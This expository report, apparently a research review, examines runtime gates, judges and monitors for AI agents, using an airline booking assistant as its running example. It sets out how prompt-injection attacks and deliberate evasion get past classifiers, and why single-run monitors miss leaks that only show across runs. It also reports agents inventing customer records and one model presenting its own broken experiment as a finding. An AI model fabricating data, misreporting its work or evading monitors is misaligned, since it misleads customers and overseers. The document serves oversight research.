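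A change of users can cause this. If the airline calibrates on routine messages in English and then opens a service in Japan, its judge may score Japanese disclosures lower. The kind of violation matters just as much. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, at its standard setting. It missed 15 percent of violations in Ray's own set of agent actions and 46 percent in AgentDojo, with a false-block rate of about 10 percent in both. A sharp rise in the number of violations does less harm to the guarantee if the violations look the same as before, because the miss rate stays the same even though the number of misses rises.

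Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 cases where the model's average error was above the target. The error among released answers exceeded the target in 14 of them. Adjusting the threshold after each observed error did not help at any of the seven speeds Kotte tried. When the data changed gradually, though, it cut the share of violated targets from 60 to 4 percent. But this method requires knowing promptly whether each answer was right, and an airline often finds out only when a customer complains, if at all.

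A new model version can also break the promise. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026), which refines the method, assumes that any trained model involved stays fixed. In the airline's case, this applies to both the judge and the assistant, because a new judge gives different scores to the same messages and a new assistant writes different messages. Chen and colleagues calibrated a claim filter on claims written by GPT-4 and then applied it to answers from a small Qwen model. The share of answers without false claims often fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Calibrating on the Qwen model's own answers avoided the mismatch. The airline should therefore collect new examples whenever it or its supplier changes a model.

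The gate can change the cases it judges. When it blocks an agent's action, the agent may try something else, and a calibration sample taken from runs without a gate contains no such second attempts.

Biased labels are harder to notice because they affect the calibration and the test alike. Suppose 100 messages disclose personal data and the judge gives 70 of them a score above 50. If the airline's staff review only messages that score above 50, they will find and label only those 70. In the calibration, a threshold of about 50 will then appear to catch every violation, although it misses 30 percent. To avoid this, staff would have to review a random sample of all messages, including those the judge scores as safe. Because violations are rare, staff would have to read a great many messages to find 19 violations.

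Incorrect labels cause errors in both directions. If reviewers label harmless messages as violations, those messages will probably have low scores, which will lower the threshold and increase false blocks. If reviewers miss subtle violations, the sample will contain too few of the cases that are hard for the judge, and the threshold will be too high. The guarantee covers only what the reviewers would have called a violation, which may differ from what breaches the airline's actual obligation to its customers.

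### Deliberate evasion

Calibration on ordinary cases does not cover deliberate attempts to get past the judge, because those messages may not resemble the violations in the sample. Better filters cannot fully solve this problem. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no efficient filter outside the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. It proves a similar result for harmful outputs.

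The theorem shows only that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the ones in their main proof behave in contrived ways, so it is little evidence of how often filters fail on the models that companies use. Their main result on prompts concerns filters that run much faster than the model and have no access to its internals. It doesn't rule out checks that use the model's activations or as much computing power as the model, although further results do cover stronger filters if the model cooperates with the attacker. The result on outputs matters only where harm is difficult to judge, because they write that a filter is trivial to build when harmful outputs are easy to recognize.

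Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot achieve safety. That follows if safety means catching every harmful prompt and output for every possible model, but a filter that catches most of them can still be useful. The theorem also doesn't affect rules that a gate can check against reliable records, such as the one on protected bookings.

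## Do runtime gates make agents more reliable in practice?

A gate can guarantee that an agent never takes a forbidden action, but not that it completes the customer's task. In experiments, blocking an action has sometimes saved a task that the action would have spoiled and sometimes left the agent stuck.

### Four gates that raised success

The best evidence that gates can help comes from *Reason Less, Verify More*. It used 50 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline customers and succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The agent's tools accept changes that the airline's policy forbids. For example, the cancellation tool cancels any existing booking, even if the fare rules forbid it. The rules appear only in the agent's instructions.

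Without gates, GPT-4o mini failed about 70 percent of the time. In 78 percent of these failures, the database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. The traces of these silent failures contained no warning, and the agent might even tell the customer that all was well, so an operator wouldn't know to retry the run.

The researchers added four gates that check the database. The gates block cancellations that break the fare rules, baggage changes that break the allowance, any change to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent hasn't read. When a gate blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

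Over five runs of each task, the success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, a gain of 12.4 points with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.0 to 21.2. A replication with 15 new random seeds per task found a gain of 12.3 points, so the result was not due to a lucky set of seeds. Both experiments used the same tasks, however, so we don't know how well the gates would work on new ones.

If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear mainly in tasks where they blocked something. They did so in 26 of the 50 tasks, and success there rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. In the other 24 it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 percent, a difference that chance could explain. Weighting the two gains by their share of the tasks gives the overall gain:

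$$0.52 \times 19.2 + 0.48 \times 5.0 \approx 12.4$$

About 10 of the 12.4 points therefore came from tasks where a gate fired.

The researchers compared each blocked call with the task's reference solution and found that the cancellation gate was right all 161 times it fired, while the baggage gate was right only 2 times out of 42. They credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the gain. But when they removed it from a larger set of five gates, success fell by only 2 points, and removing any one of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points. Differences this small could be chance. Still, all nine blocks by one of those other gates were correct, so a correct block doesn't necessarily help the agent finish the task.

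*Reason Less, Verify More* describes its gates as a deterministic guarantee, but the guarantee holds only as long as the gates' code doesn't crash, because a gate that crashes lets the call through. The researchers made the gates fail open in this way so that a faulty gate wouldn't block legitimate calls. For requirement B, the airline would have to make the gates fail closed, which could reduce the gain in success.

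### Where gates had little to add

The researchers also tried gates in a retail setting, where the tools already reject most forbidden changes. With gates, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a faulty gate that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted. On a function-calling benchmark, a gate never fired in 200 tasks, and the success rate was 52.5 percent without it and 51.0 percent with it.

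The benefit also depends on how often the agent tries to break a rule. On eight airline tasks chosen because they provoke violations, the gain was 30 points instead of 12.4. An operator who tests a gate only on such tasks will therefore overestimate its value in ordinary use.

Stronger models break fewer rules but still break some. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, the four gates fired in 43 of 250 runs, and success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent. This evidence is weaker because nobody has replicated it and the confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Success fell on three of the tasks in which gates fired. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, broke at least one rule in 18 percent of the benchmark's airline tasks when it had no gate.

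### A gate that blocked most of the agent's work

Ray tested gates that rely on a fallible judge. An agent running on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model performed tasks from AgentDojo while reading material that contained an attacker's instructions. A smaller Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, scored every tool call, and the gate blocked calls that scored in the upper half of the scale. Ray ran the agent 949 times with the gate and 949 times without it.

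Attacks succeeded in 4.7 percent of runs without the gate and 0.4 percent with it. But the gate blocked 78 percent of all tool calls, and task success fell from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. The table gives the number of runs with each outcome, first without the gate and then with it.

| Kind of task | Runs | Successful attacks | Completed tasks | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 12 → 0 | 55 → 54 | 91% |
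| Messaging | 105 | 25 → 3 | 23 → 17 | 60% |
| Travel | 140 | 8 → 1 | 15 → 9 | 62% |
| Office work | 560 | 0 → 0 | 148 → 91 | 85% |
| All | 949 | 45 → 4 | 241 → 171 | 78% |

The losses were so high because the same gate was applied in all four areas, including office work, where no attack succeeded even without it. Office tasks made up 57 of the 70 completed tasks lost. In the other three areas, the gate prevented 41 attacks with a loss of 13 completed tasks, a trade-off many operators would accept.

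Every run in the experiment contained an attack, unlike ordinary traffic. If only one conversation in a thousand contained an attack and the gate's effects were otherwise the same, the gate would prevent about four successful attacks and lose about 7,400 completed tasks in 100,000 conversations. A bank might accept this if a single attack could empty an account, but an airline protecting seat reservations probably would not.

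A lighter gate, which used a 7-billion-parameter judge with a higher threshold, blocked 12 percent of calls. Task success stayed almost the same, at 24.3 percent, but this gate stopped fewer attacks than the stricter one. Attacks still succeeded in 3.2 percent of runs, and the improvement was not statistically significant across the task areas.

### Why offline scores can't predict the result

Ray repeated the 389 banking, messaging and travel runs and compared outcomes pair by pair. In 34 pairs, the attack succeeded only without the stricter gate, but in 5 it succeeded only with the gate. A gate can cause such a failure because blocking a call changes the text the model continues from. The agent then takes a different route, which may lead it into a different attack. This is a closed loop, meaning that the controller's interventions change what the model does next.

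Some of these five cases may be due to chance, so Ray goes too far in taking them as proof that the gate altered the agent's later behaviour. Outcomes also changed without a gate. The same 389 runs produced 45 successful attacks in the main experiment and 38 in the repeat, so at least seven outcomes differed for other reasons.

Ray's mathematical argument doesn't depend on these cases. Ray considers two agents that behave identically without a gate, and a judge that is equally accurate on both. When the gate blocks each agent's first forbidden action, one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation. To prevent all harm, the gate has to intervene more often with the second agent. Judge scores and recordings made without a gate are the same for both agents, so the operator has to run the agent with the gate on to find the difference.

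Gemma-2-9B was the reference judge in Ray's offline tests. At its strictest live setting on banking tasks, it blocked 35 percent of calls, and task success fell from 41 to 33 percent. Successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9, and that drop could be due to chance.

### What the agent does after a block

A gate helps complete a task only if the agent finds another way to proceed. In one airline task in *Reason Less, Verify More*, the agent kept triggering the same gate and failed all five runs. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports a similar problem with coding agents. In 55 of 300 runs with its guardrail, the agent left some harmless work unfinished that it could have done.

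*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents recover from blocked actions, using 2,970 runs of airline and retail tasks with two small open models. In some runs, the same model also checked each proposed action and sent rejected ones back for revision. On retail tasks, this verifier caught 94 percent of one model's forbidden proposals. Yet at most 5.3 percent of runs in any setting completed the task without a violation. Sah and colleagues attribute this to poor recovery, since agents usually stalled or repeated themselves after a block. More retries would probably not have helped, because when the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, it gave the same reason each time.

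Their own data suggest another cause. An audit found invented customer or order numbers in 93.7 percent of that model's retail runs. In one run, a customer declined to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. The controls intervened in only about half of the retail runs, so they must have missed many violations found in the audit. The 94 percent figure probably reflects a narrower standard than the audit's. A deterministic gate could reject any customer number that didn't come from an earlier tool result, much as Sah and colleagues propose. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the main finding as very low because it rests on a single study.

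The location of the check also matters. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that a banking agent must verify a customer's identity before changing anything. One version used a state machine that divided the conversation into phases and allowed only certain tools in each. Success fell from 46.2 to 20.0 percent, and 4.4 percent of conversations still contained an unverified change, about the same as with no control. The software had to infer the current phase, and a wrong inference could let a forbidden change through.

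Lim and colleagues then applied the same rule directly to the tools that make changes. This gate prevented harm without noticeably affecting the agent's performance. None of the 467 changes happened before verification, and the success rate was 49.0 percent, statistically no different from the original 46.2 percent. The average cost per task rose from 0.9 to 2.2 cents, partly because some conversations became longer.

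In Soteria, a model writes a plan before the agent acts, and software checks the plan against the rules. If the gate later blocks a call, the agent can recover by following the plan to a permitted step. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88 percent of airline tasks without breaking a rule, up from 52 percent, but the cost per task rose from 32 cents to 80 cents.

He and colleagues compared Soteria with two existing rule-based monitors that offer no plan. On retail tasks, these monitors lowered the share of tasks completed without a violation in seven of eight comparisons. On airline tasks, they raised it in four and lowered it in four. Each comparison used a single attempt per task, so small differences mean little. Soteria had no violations, but its monitor and the scoring used the same rules, which the researchers corrected while auditing the results. This result is therefore weak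 evidence about any rules they overlooked.

### Control, better instructions and extra computing

When an operator adds a gate, the agent often also gets better instructions or more computing time, which could explain part of any gain. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* make no extra model calls, but each rejection identifies the rule the agent was about to break. The researchers did not test rejections without a reason or a prompt that stated the same rules more forcefully.

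Better instructions can't solve every case. In one airline task, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the rules forbid. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs with gates, and in at most one of 16 without them. Reminding the agent of the rule would probably not have helped, because it had been misled about the facts. The gate used the booking record rather than what the customer said.

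Instructions alone can prevent many violations. When Lim and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 written guidance on banking procedures, the share of conversations with an unverified change fell from 41.7 to 15.6 percent, but task success also fell, from 25.0 to 15.6 percent. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) likewise found that putting the policy in the prompt sharply reduced violations, though many remained.

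Extra computation alone did little to improve task completion in experiments by Sah and colleagues. Planning and checking used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, yet GPT-OSS-20B completed 23.3 percent of airline tasks with the full system and 22.7 percent without it. These completion rates include runs with violations.

Soteria's developers added its parts one at a time, which gives a better idea of what the gate contributes. The table shows the share of airline tasks completed without a violation and the cost per task.

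| | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 34%, 3 cents | 28%, 2 cents |
| Plan only | 44%, 10 cents | 32%, 11 cents |
| Checked plan with reusable parts | 50%, 15 cents | 38%, 12 cents |
| The same with the gate | 60%, 13 cents | 62%, 13 cents |

Planning accounted for nearly all of the extra cost and some of the gain. Adding the gate to planning gained another 10 points for one model and 24 for the other, at about the same cost. No version had the gate without planning, so the gate might do less on its own.

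### StateM

*StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest improvements from runtime control, but it is hard to tell what caused them. StateM divides a long task into stages, and the agent must pass checks before moving on. A file called a runbook lists the stages, instructions and checks.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents perform by typing commands, GPT-5.5 scored 92.1 percent with StateM, against a published 83.1 percent without it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.3 percent with StateM, against 84.9 percent without it. The 95.3 percent would fall to 93.3 if nine runs flagged for possible cheating counted as failures. One task was to set up a web server that updates when somebody submits new files. GPT-5.5 failed all five attempts without StateM and passed all five with it, because StateM required it to demonstrate a complete update before finishing.

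The scores without StateM come from published results, not new runs under matched conditions. The runbook also contains lessons from earlier failures on the same benchmark, including subject knowledge and, for one kind of task, a convention that only the scoring program used. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't separate the effect of the control software from that of the runbook's contents.

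The researchers found much smaller gains on BusinessBench, where they ran the same model with and without StateM on tasks they had set aside. The average score over six kinds of task rose from 84.7 to 85.2 percent. Scores rose by 12.2 points on budget approval and 9.2 on machine operation, but fell by 2.8 on code restructuring and 3.7 on online stock management. On Terminal-Bench, the runbook written for GPT-5.5 slightly lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score, from 82.7 to 82.0 percent. After they adapted the runbook to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its score rose to 88.1 percent.

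Qin and colleagues write that StateM can stop an agent from skipping a listed requirement but can't catch one that is missing from the runbook and that the agent hasn't added. They also note that some checks rely only on the agent's confirmation that it has done something, and the agent can be wrong. If the airline's runbook doesn't call for comparing the new flight time with the customer's request, an assistant can pass every check and still book the evening flight.

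*Co-Sight Harness* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports another large improvement, at the telecommunications company ZTE. In a test of 120 cases, the share of long design workflows that finished without human help rose from 50 to 100 percent. The team had added gates and improved the supply of technical knowledge together, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the gates alone.

### Waiting time

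Exact rules add almost no delay. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured a purely rule-based check at 0.00 seconds per robot task. Guards that use one small specialised model took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and those that use larger models or several model calls took 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

For software agents, *StepGuard* (2026) reports about 0.6 seconds per check. With just over four tool calls per task, the checks added 2.5 seconds, or 7 percent of the total time, which a customer in a chat would hardly notice. In most of these experiments, the work that agents left unfinished was a bigger drawback than the delay.

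### When a gate is worth its cost

Gates are most likely to raise success rates when tools accept forbidden changes, the agent often attempts them, and reliable records show whether a change is allowed. The agent also needs another way to finish the task. The airline's cancellation gate meets the first three conditions if its booking system is as permissive as the benchmark's. A checked plan may help meet the fourth.

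If the agent rarely breaks the rule, or can't recover after a block, a gate may prevent harm without raising the agent's success rate. The gate can still be worthwhile, as in Lim and colleagues' banking experiment, because one unverified account change may matter more than a slightly higher cost per conversation.

A gate does more harm than good when the tools already enforce the rule, or when an imprecise judge blocks ordinary work to prevent attacks that rarely succeed. The airline should fix or remove a baggage gate that is right only 5 percent of the time. Before relying on any gate, it should run the assistant with and without the gate on a representative sample of conversations, and count the violations prevented and the customers left without help.

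Even with all four gates, GPT-4o mini failed in 58 percent of the airline runs. It failed about half the time in the 24 tasks where no gate ever fired.

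## Why can a fluent and permitted output still miss its objective?

A run can fail without triggering any gate, because the controls may have no way to detect the failure. Suppose a customer with a court hearing in Boston asks the airline's assistant for a flight tomorrow that arrives before noon. A flight that lands at 10:15 a.m. has seats available, but the assistant moves the booking to a later one and writes, "I've moved you to tomorrow's 11:40 a.m. flight, which lands in Boston at 3:00 p.m. There is no change fee."

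Even if the airline runs every kind of control at once, this rebooking passes them all.

| Control | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token mask | The tool call fits the schema and names one of the customer's own bookings | Pass |
| Fare gate | The ticket allows changes | Pass |
| Spending gate | The waived fee is within the limit | Pass |
| Activation sensors | Politeness and negativity are inside their bands | Pass |
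| Personal-data judge | The message reveals nothing to a third party | Pass |
| Claim filter | Every statement in the reply matches the flight record | Pass |

The customer will miss the hearing even though none of these controls has malfunctioned. At least four different faults could cause this, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### The deadline was never a rule

The customer's deadline reached the model as text, which made some tokens more likely, but no check included it. The airline wrote its fare rules and spending limits long before this customer had to be in court. *Reason Less, Verify More* found silent failures in which the airline often had a rule that its tools failed to apply. In this case no rule covered the deadline, so even a perfect gate could not have enforced it.

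*Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "goal encoding" for translating human intentions into formal targets. The formal version can omit a requirement, measure a stand-in for the real aim, or ignore the circumstances of use. If it omits a requirement, several solutions may satisfy it equally well. The 10:15 and 3:00 flights satisfy the airline's checks equally well, so the model or search tool chooses between them on some other basis, such as the lower fare. The paper is conceptual and takes its examples from health care, power grids and underground exploration, so it helps explain such failures but not estimate how common they are.

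The airline could add a rule about deadlines, but nobody can list every customer's wishes in advance. Other customers will want to sit near a relative on a separate booking, avoid a certain airport, or have time for a wheelchair transfer.

### The deciding fact was missing

A rule about deadlines also needs an arrival time. If the airline's flight search returns only departure times, the 11:40 flight looks like a flight before noon, and a gate with the right deadline can't check whether the flight arrives in time. The deadline itself could also be missing, if the customer explained the hearing to staff by phone and the assistant received only the chat.

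Xiao and colleagues argue that better optimisation cannot fully recover what the data leave out, and that when the data and the objective both fall short, repairing only one is not enough. For example, a system can't apply a rule that flights must arrive by noon if it lacks arrival times, and adding those times won't make it reject an afternoon flight unless a check enforces the rule.

Some facts don't exist yet when the controller has to decide. An assistant may make a good choice in booking a flight due at 10:15, but the customer can still miss a hearing if fog keeps the plane on the runway until one o'clock.

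### Blocking the wrong flight doesn't book the right one

Suppose the airline now has both the rule and the arrival times. The gate blocks the 3:00 flight, and the assistant apologises and closes the conversation. The assistant has broken no rule, but the customer has no morning flight.

Getting the customer to Boston requires an action, and a gate that only blocks actions can't make the assistant take it. Such a gate has the same problem with the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the 10:15 flight is full, no booking will work, and the assistant can help most by telling the customer while there is still time to catch a train. The number of rule violations would be zero whether the assistant did this or gave up.

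### The fault lies in a pattern across runs

Sometimes each run is acceptable by itself and the fault appears only when somebody compares runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant. A user asks it to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share which calendar slots are free or busy, but not why a slot is busy.

Two versions of the same week could have the same free slots. In one, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and the assistant proposes slot 10. In the other, that busy slot holds a confidential job interview, and the assistant proposes slot 11. Both proposals are for free slots, and neither mentions the interview. But if the interview changed the proposal, a colleague who knows the assistant's habits could work out that something unusual is in the calendar.

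The rule that the assistant has broken compares any two runs, $t$ and $t'$:

$$\mathrm{low}(t)=\mathrm{low}(t') \;\wedge\; D(\mathrm{hi}(t))=D(\mathrm{hi}(t')) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t))=\alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t'))$$

Here $\mathrm{low}$ is the open part of the task, such as the user's request, and $\mathrm{hi}$ is the sensitive context, the full calendar. $D$ keeps only the part of the calendar that the assistant may use, the list of free and busy slots. $\mathrm{obs}$ is what the assistant discloses, and $\alpha$ keeps the details that matter to the policy, such as the slot offered. So if two runs have the same request and the same free slots, the assistant must make the same offer in both.

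Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this rule. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm on some run $t$. An assistant that only ever produces $t$ obeys the rule, because it makes the same offer every time, so the alarm is false for that assistant. The same argument applies to every run, so a monitor without false alarms can never raise an alarm.

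Much of this follows from Schneider's older point that a monitor checking one run at a time cannot enforce a rule that compares several runs, and Pandey and colleagues say their ingredients are classical. The theorem is still useful to an operator because it doesn't depend on how the monitor works, so a larger judge or a more detailed trace of the same run would not overcome this limit.

A monitor can catch these violations if false alarms are acceptable. For example, it could block every proposal once the assistant has read why a slot is busy, but this would also block most harmless proposals. The alternatives are to compare runs while the system is in service or to test the assistant in advance on matched calendars. The simplest solution may be to give the assistant only the list of free and busy slots, so that its offer can't depend on the interview. However, the assistant then can't use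 the reasons helpfully either, for instance to avoid a slot just after a long journey.

Comparing runs is harder when the model samples its output. An assistant that picks at random between two free slots will make different offers in about half of all matched pairs, even if it leaks nothing. The comparison must therefore test whether the hidden reason changes the odds of each offer. Pandey and colleagues show that no finite number of runs can settle this with certainty for every possible assistant, so even a monitor that compares runs gives only statistical evidence.

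A pattern like this may have affected the airline's customer. Suppose the assistant tends to offer the 10:15 flight to people who write in English and the 3:00 flight to people who write in Spanish. The fare rules permit every offer, and a reviewer could not see the problem from any single conversation.

### Nine judges and sixty live runs

Pandey and colleagues tested how real judges handle the calendar case by showing it to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran ten variations of the scenario three times each. The models first judged every action separately, then saw both runs together in another test.

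| What the judge saw | Trials in which it objected |
|---|---|
| The leaking pair, one action at a time | Eight judges: 0 of 30. Kimi-K2.6: 3 of 30 |
| A harmless pair, one action at a time | Seven judges: 0 of 30. Kimi-K2.6: 1 of 30. DeepSeek V4 Pro: 2 of 30 |
| An obvious breach, forwarding information to an outsider | All nine judges: 30 of 30 |
| Both leaking runs together | Eight judges: 30 of 30. Llama-4-Maverick: 17 of 30 |

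All of the judges stopped the obvious breach every time, so they were not simply lenient. Kimi's three objections are close to its rate on harmless runs, so they probably reflect general caution. Llama's result shows that a judge can have the necessary information and still miss the violation. The comparison does not include how often the judges would flag two harmless runs shown together, which an operator would need to know before using such a check.

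None of this shows that agents often leak information in this way. The researchers found no leak in 80 scheduling runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which puts the true rate below 3.7 percent with 95 percent confidence. An earlier analysis of the same test had reported a significant hidden signal, but when the researchers read the raw outputs, they found that both versions offered identical slots. Their software had been counting an incidental difference in wording.

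Another experiment, with 60 live runs per setting, tested a different fault that a single run can reveal. The assistant could share parts of a calendar, but the user had agreed to only a limited amount of sharing in total. With no guard, an agent running on Qwen3-30B exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each disclosure was allowed on its own. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total, like the gate with the spending cap, reduced the number to zero and blocked none of the 60 harmless runs. A second agent, based on Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard. An operator should therefore check whether a gate lacks a record it could keep before concluding that no gate could catch the fault.

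### Why agreement and confidence miss consistent mistakes

An operator who can't write the objective as a rule may look for signs of uncertainty instead. One method is to run the model several times and withhold the answer if the results differ. If $p$ is the chance that a single run picks the 3:00 flight, the chance that five independent runs all pick it is $p^5$.

If the assistant is undecided, with $p$ at 50 percent, all five runs pick the wrong flight only about 3 percent of the time. If $p$ is 95 percent, they do so 77 percent of the time, and the mistake appears to have unanimous support. A missing fact tends to cause this kind of consistent mistake. If the search tool never returns arrival times, every run lacks them, so a hundred runs would be no better than five.

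Confidence scores have the same weakness. They reflect how strongly a model favours an answer given the text it has, and the model can strongly favour a wrong one. In Kotte's experiments, the models' confidence was a poor guide to how often they were wrong.

Asking several different models helps only if at least one of them has information or detects something that the others don't. In the calendar test, nine judges from eight developers approved the leaking runs in 267 of 270 trials, so a majority vote would have approved every leaking run. Each run was acceptable by itself, so the approvals weren't really errors of judgement, but they show that broad agreement can't replace a fact that none of the judges received.

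If three of five runs choose the afternoon flight and two choose the morning one, the airline still has a good reason to ask the customer. But it shouldn't treat agreement among the runs as proof that the flight is right.

### Can another model judge whether the work is good?

Current models judge poorly when asked directly whether open-ended work achieves its aim. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

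Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched them 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and every other model's result could be explained by chance. Because there were so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

The models did poorly partly because they judged the wrong thing. Each proposal answered a question, and the instructions told the judges not to focus on how well it did so. When two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations still relied mainly on how well each answered it in 42 percent of cases. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when Baig and colleagues removed the question, although only 18 pairs were involved. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' stated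 probabilities by as much as 25 points, and models that shifted more tended to be less accurate.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Judging a research plan is also much harder than judging whether a flight lands before noon. The result is therefore a reason for caution about aims that people themselves find hard to define, but it is weak evidence of how a model would judge a simple rebooking.

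Good presentation can hide weak substance. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals by six models with papers that human researchers went on to publish. Experts who didn't know which were which found the models' proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. A judge swayed by good writing will therefore tend to overrate the models' proposals.

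### Model work against an employer's standard

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) compares models' work with the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its own employees, on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

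In a failure much like the afternoon flight, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with an output limit so short that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Such a report can be fluent and break no rule, yet still mislead anyone who relies on it.

Newer models did better, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six in November and found that none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious problem for an operator who wants a model to check itself.

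A model can meet 82 percent of criteria on average and still complete very few tasks. If a task has ten criteria and the model independently meets each one 82 percent of the time, it meets all ten only about 14 percent of the time. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of criteria on a benchmark of long office projects, but met all of them on just 3 percent of tasks. Similarly, for the airline's customer, the passenger, city, date and fee were right but the hour was wrong.

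Having a second agent critique the work does not ensure that it meets its objective. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a test in which people compared models' work on freelance projects with that of paid professionals. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the test first appeared. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that a second agent had reviewed each piece of work like a demanding client, and the first had then revised it. The review may well have contributed to the improvement, but most projects still fell short of the professional's work.

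### Turning part of the objective into a check

Runtime controls may still help models meet objectives, because models do much better when success has a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems, each with a measurable result, and had them design successive experiments while a separate program wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores with less than half the computing of the best human attempts, though the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient. TasteVal fixed the problem and the measure of success in advance, and the model had to find a good way to reach that goal. This is a different skill from the one TASTE tests, so the two results don't conflict.

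For the Boston customer, the airline can similarly use an acceptance test, a check that the finished work has to pass. Before searching for flights, the assistant records the latest acceptable arrival, noon tomorrow Boston time, in a field. The gate then compares that field with the arrival time in the flight record. The comparison is exact, so the remaining risk is that the assistant fills in the field wrongly or leaves it empty. The clearest measured benefit of such a test comes from StateM's web-server task, which GPT-5.5 completed only when it had to demonstrate the result. That is a single task, and the software also helped the agent in other ways.

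The assistant can also ask for clarification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this instead of calling a tool when Pandey and colleagues tested it with a deliberately vague calendar request. But if one customer in twenty has a deadline that the assistant would otherwise overlook, it has to ask all twenty to help that one.

A confirmation step may be more worthwhile, because the customer has information that the airline's checks lack. The assistant could write, "This flight lands at 3:00 p.m. Shall I book it?" A gate can enforce this as an ordinary safety property by blocking any booking change until the customer has agreed to a message showing the arrival time. Confirmation won't help a customer who agrees without reading, and it doesn't find the 10:15 flight.

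Narrower tasks are easier to hand over completely. Epoch removed basic chart-making from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. But when Epoch asked the same model to design a graphic in its house style, the model included too much information. The airline might likewise let its assistant change seats without supervision but have a person handle rebookings that must meet a deadline.

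Human review also has limits, because reviewers often disagree. In TASTE, researchers' first preferences between proposals matched those of their colleagues only 53 percent of the time. Discussion did not improve agreement overall. Agreement after discussion was 68 percent for judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident, but these were fewer than a fifth of the total. Each researcher spent about six minutes scoring a proposal and another four discussing it. An airline could spend that long on a disputed refund, but hardly on every rebooking.

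### How a check can pass while the aim fails

Every acceptance test measures a proxy, something easier to check than the aim itself. If the airline's test compares only the hour of arrival, a flight that lands at 10:15 on the day after the hearing will pass. If the airline adds the date to the test, a flight that lands at 11:55 will still pass, even though the courthouse is forty minutes from the airport. Each correction rules out one kind of mistake, but not the kinds nobody has thought of.

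An imperfect test can still be very useful. Suppose 60 percent of the assistant's rebookings suit the customer, and a test passes all of those and one in ten of the others. Of every 100 rebookings, 64 pass, and 60 of those, or about 94 percent, suit the customer.

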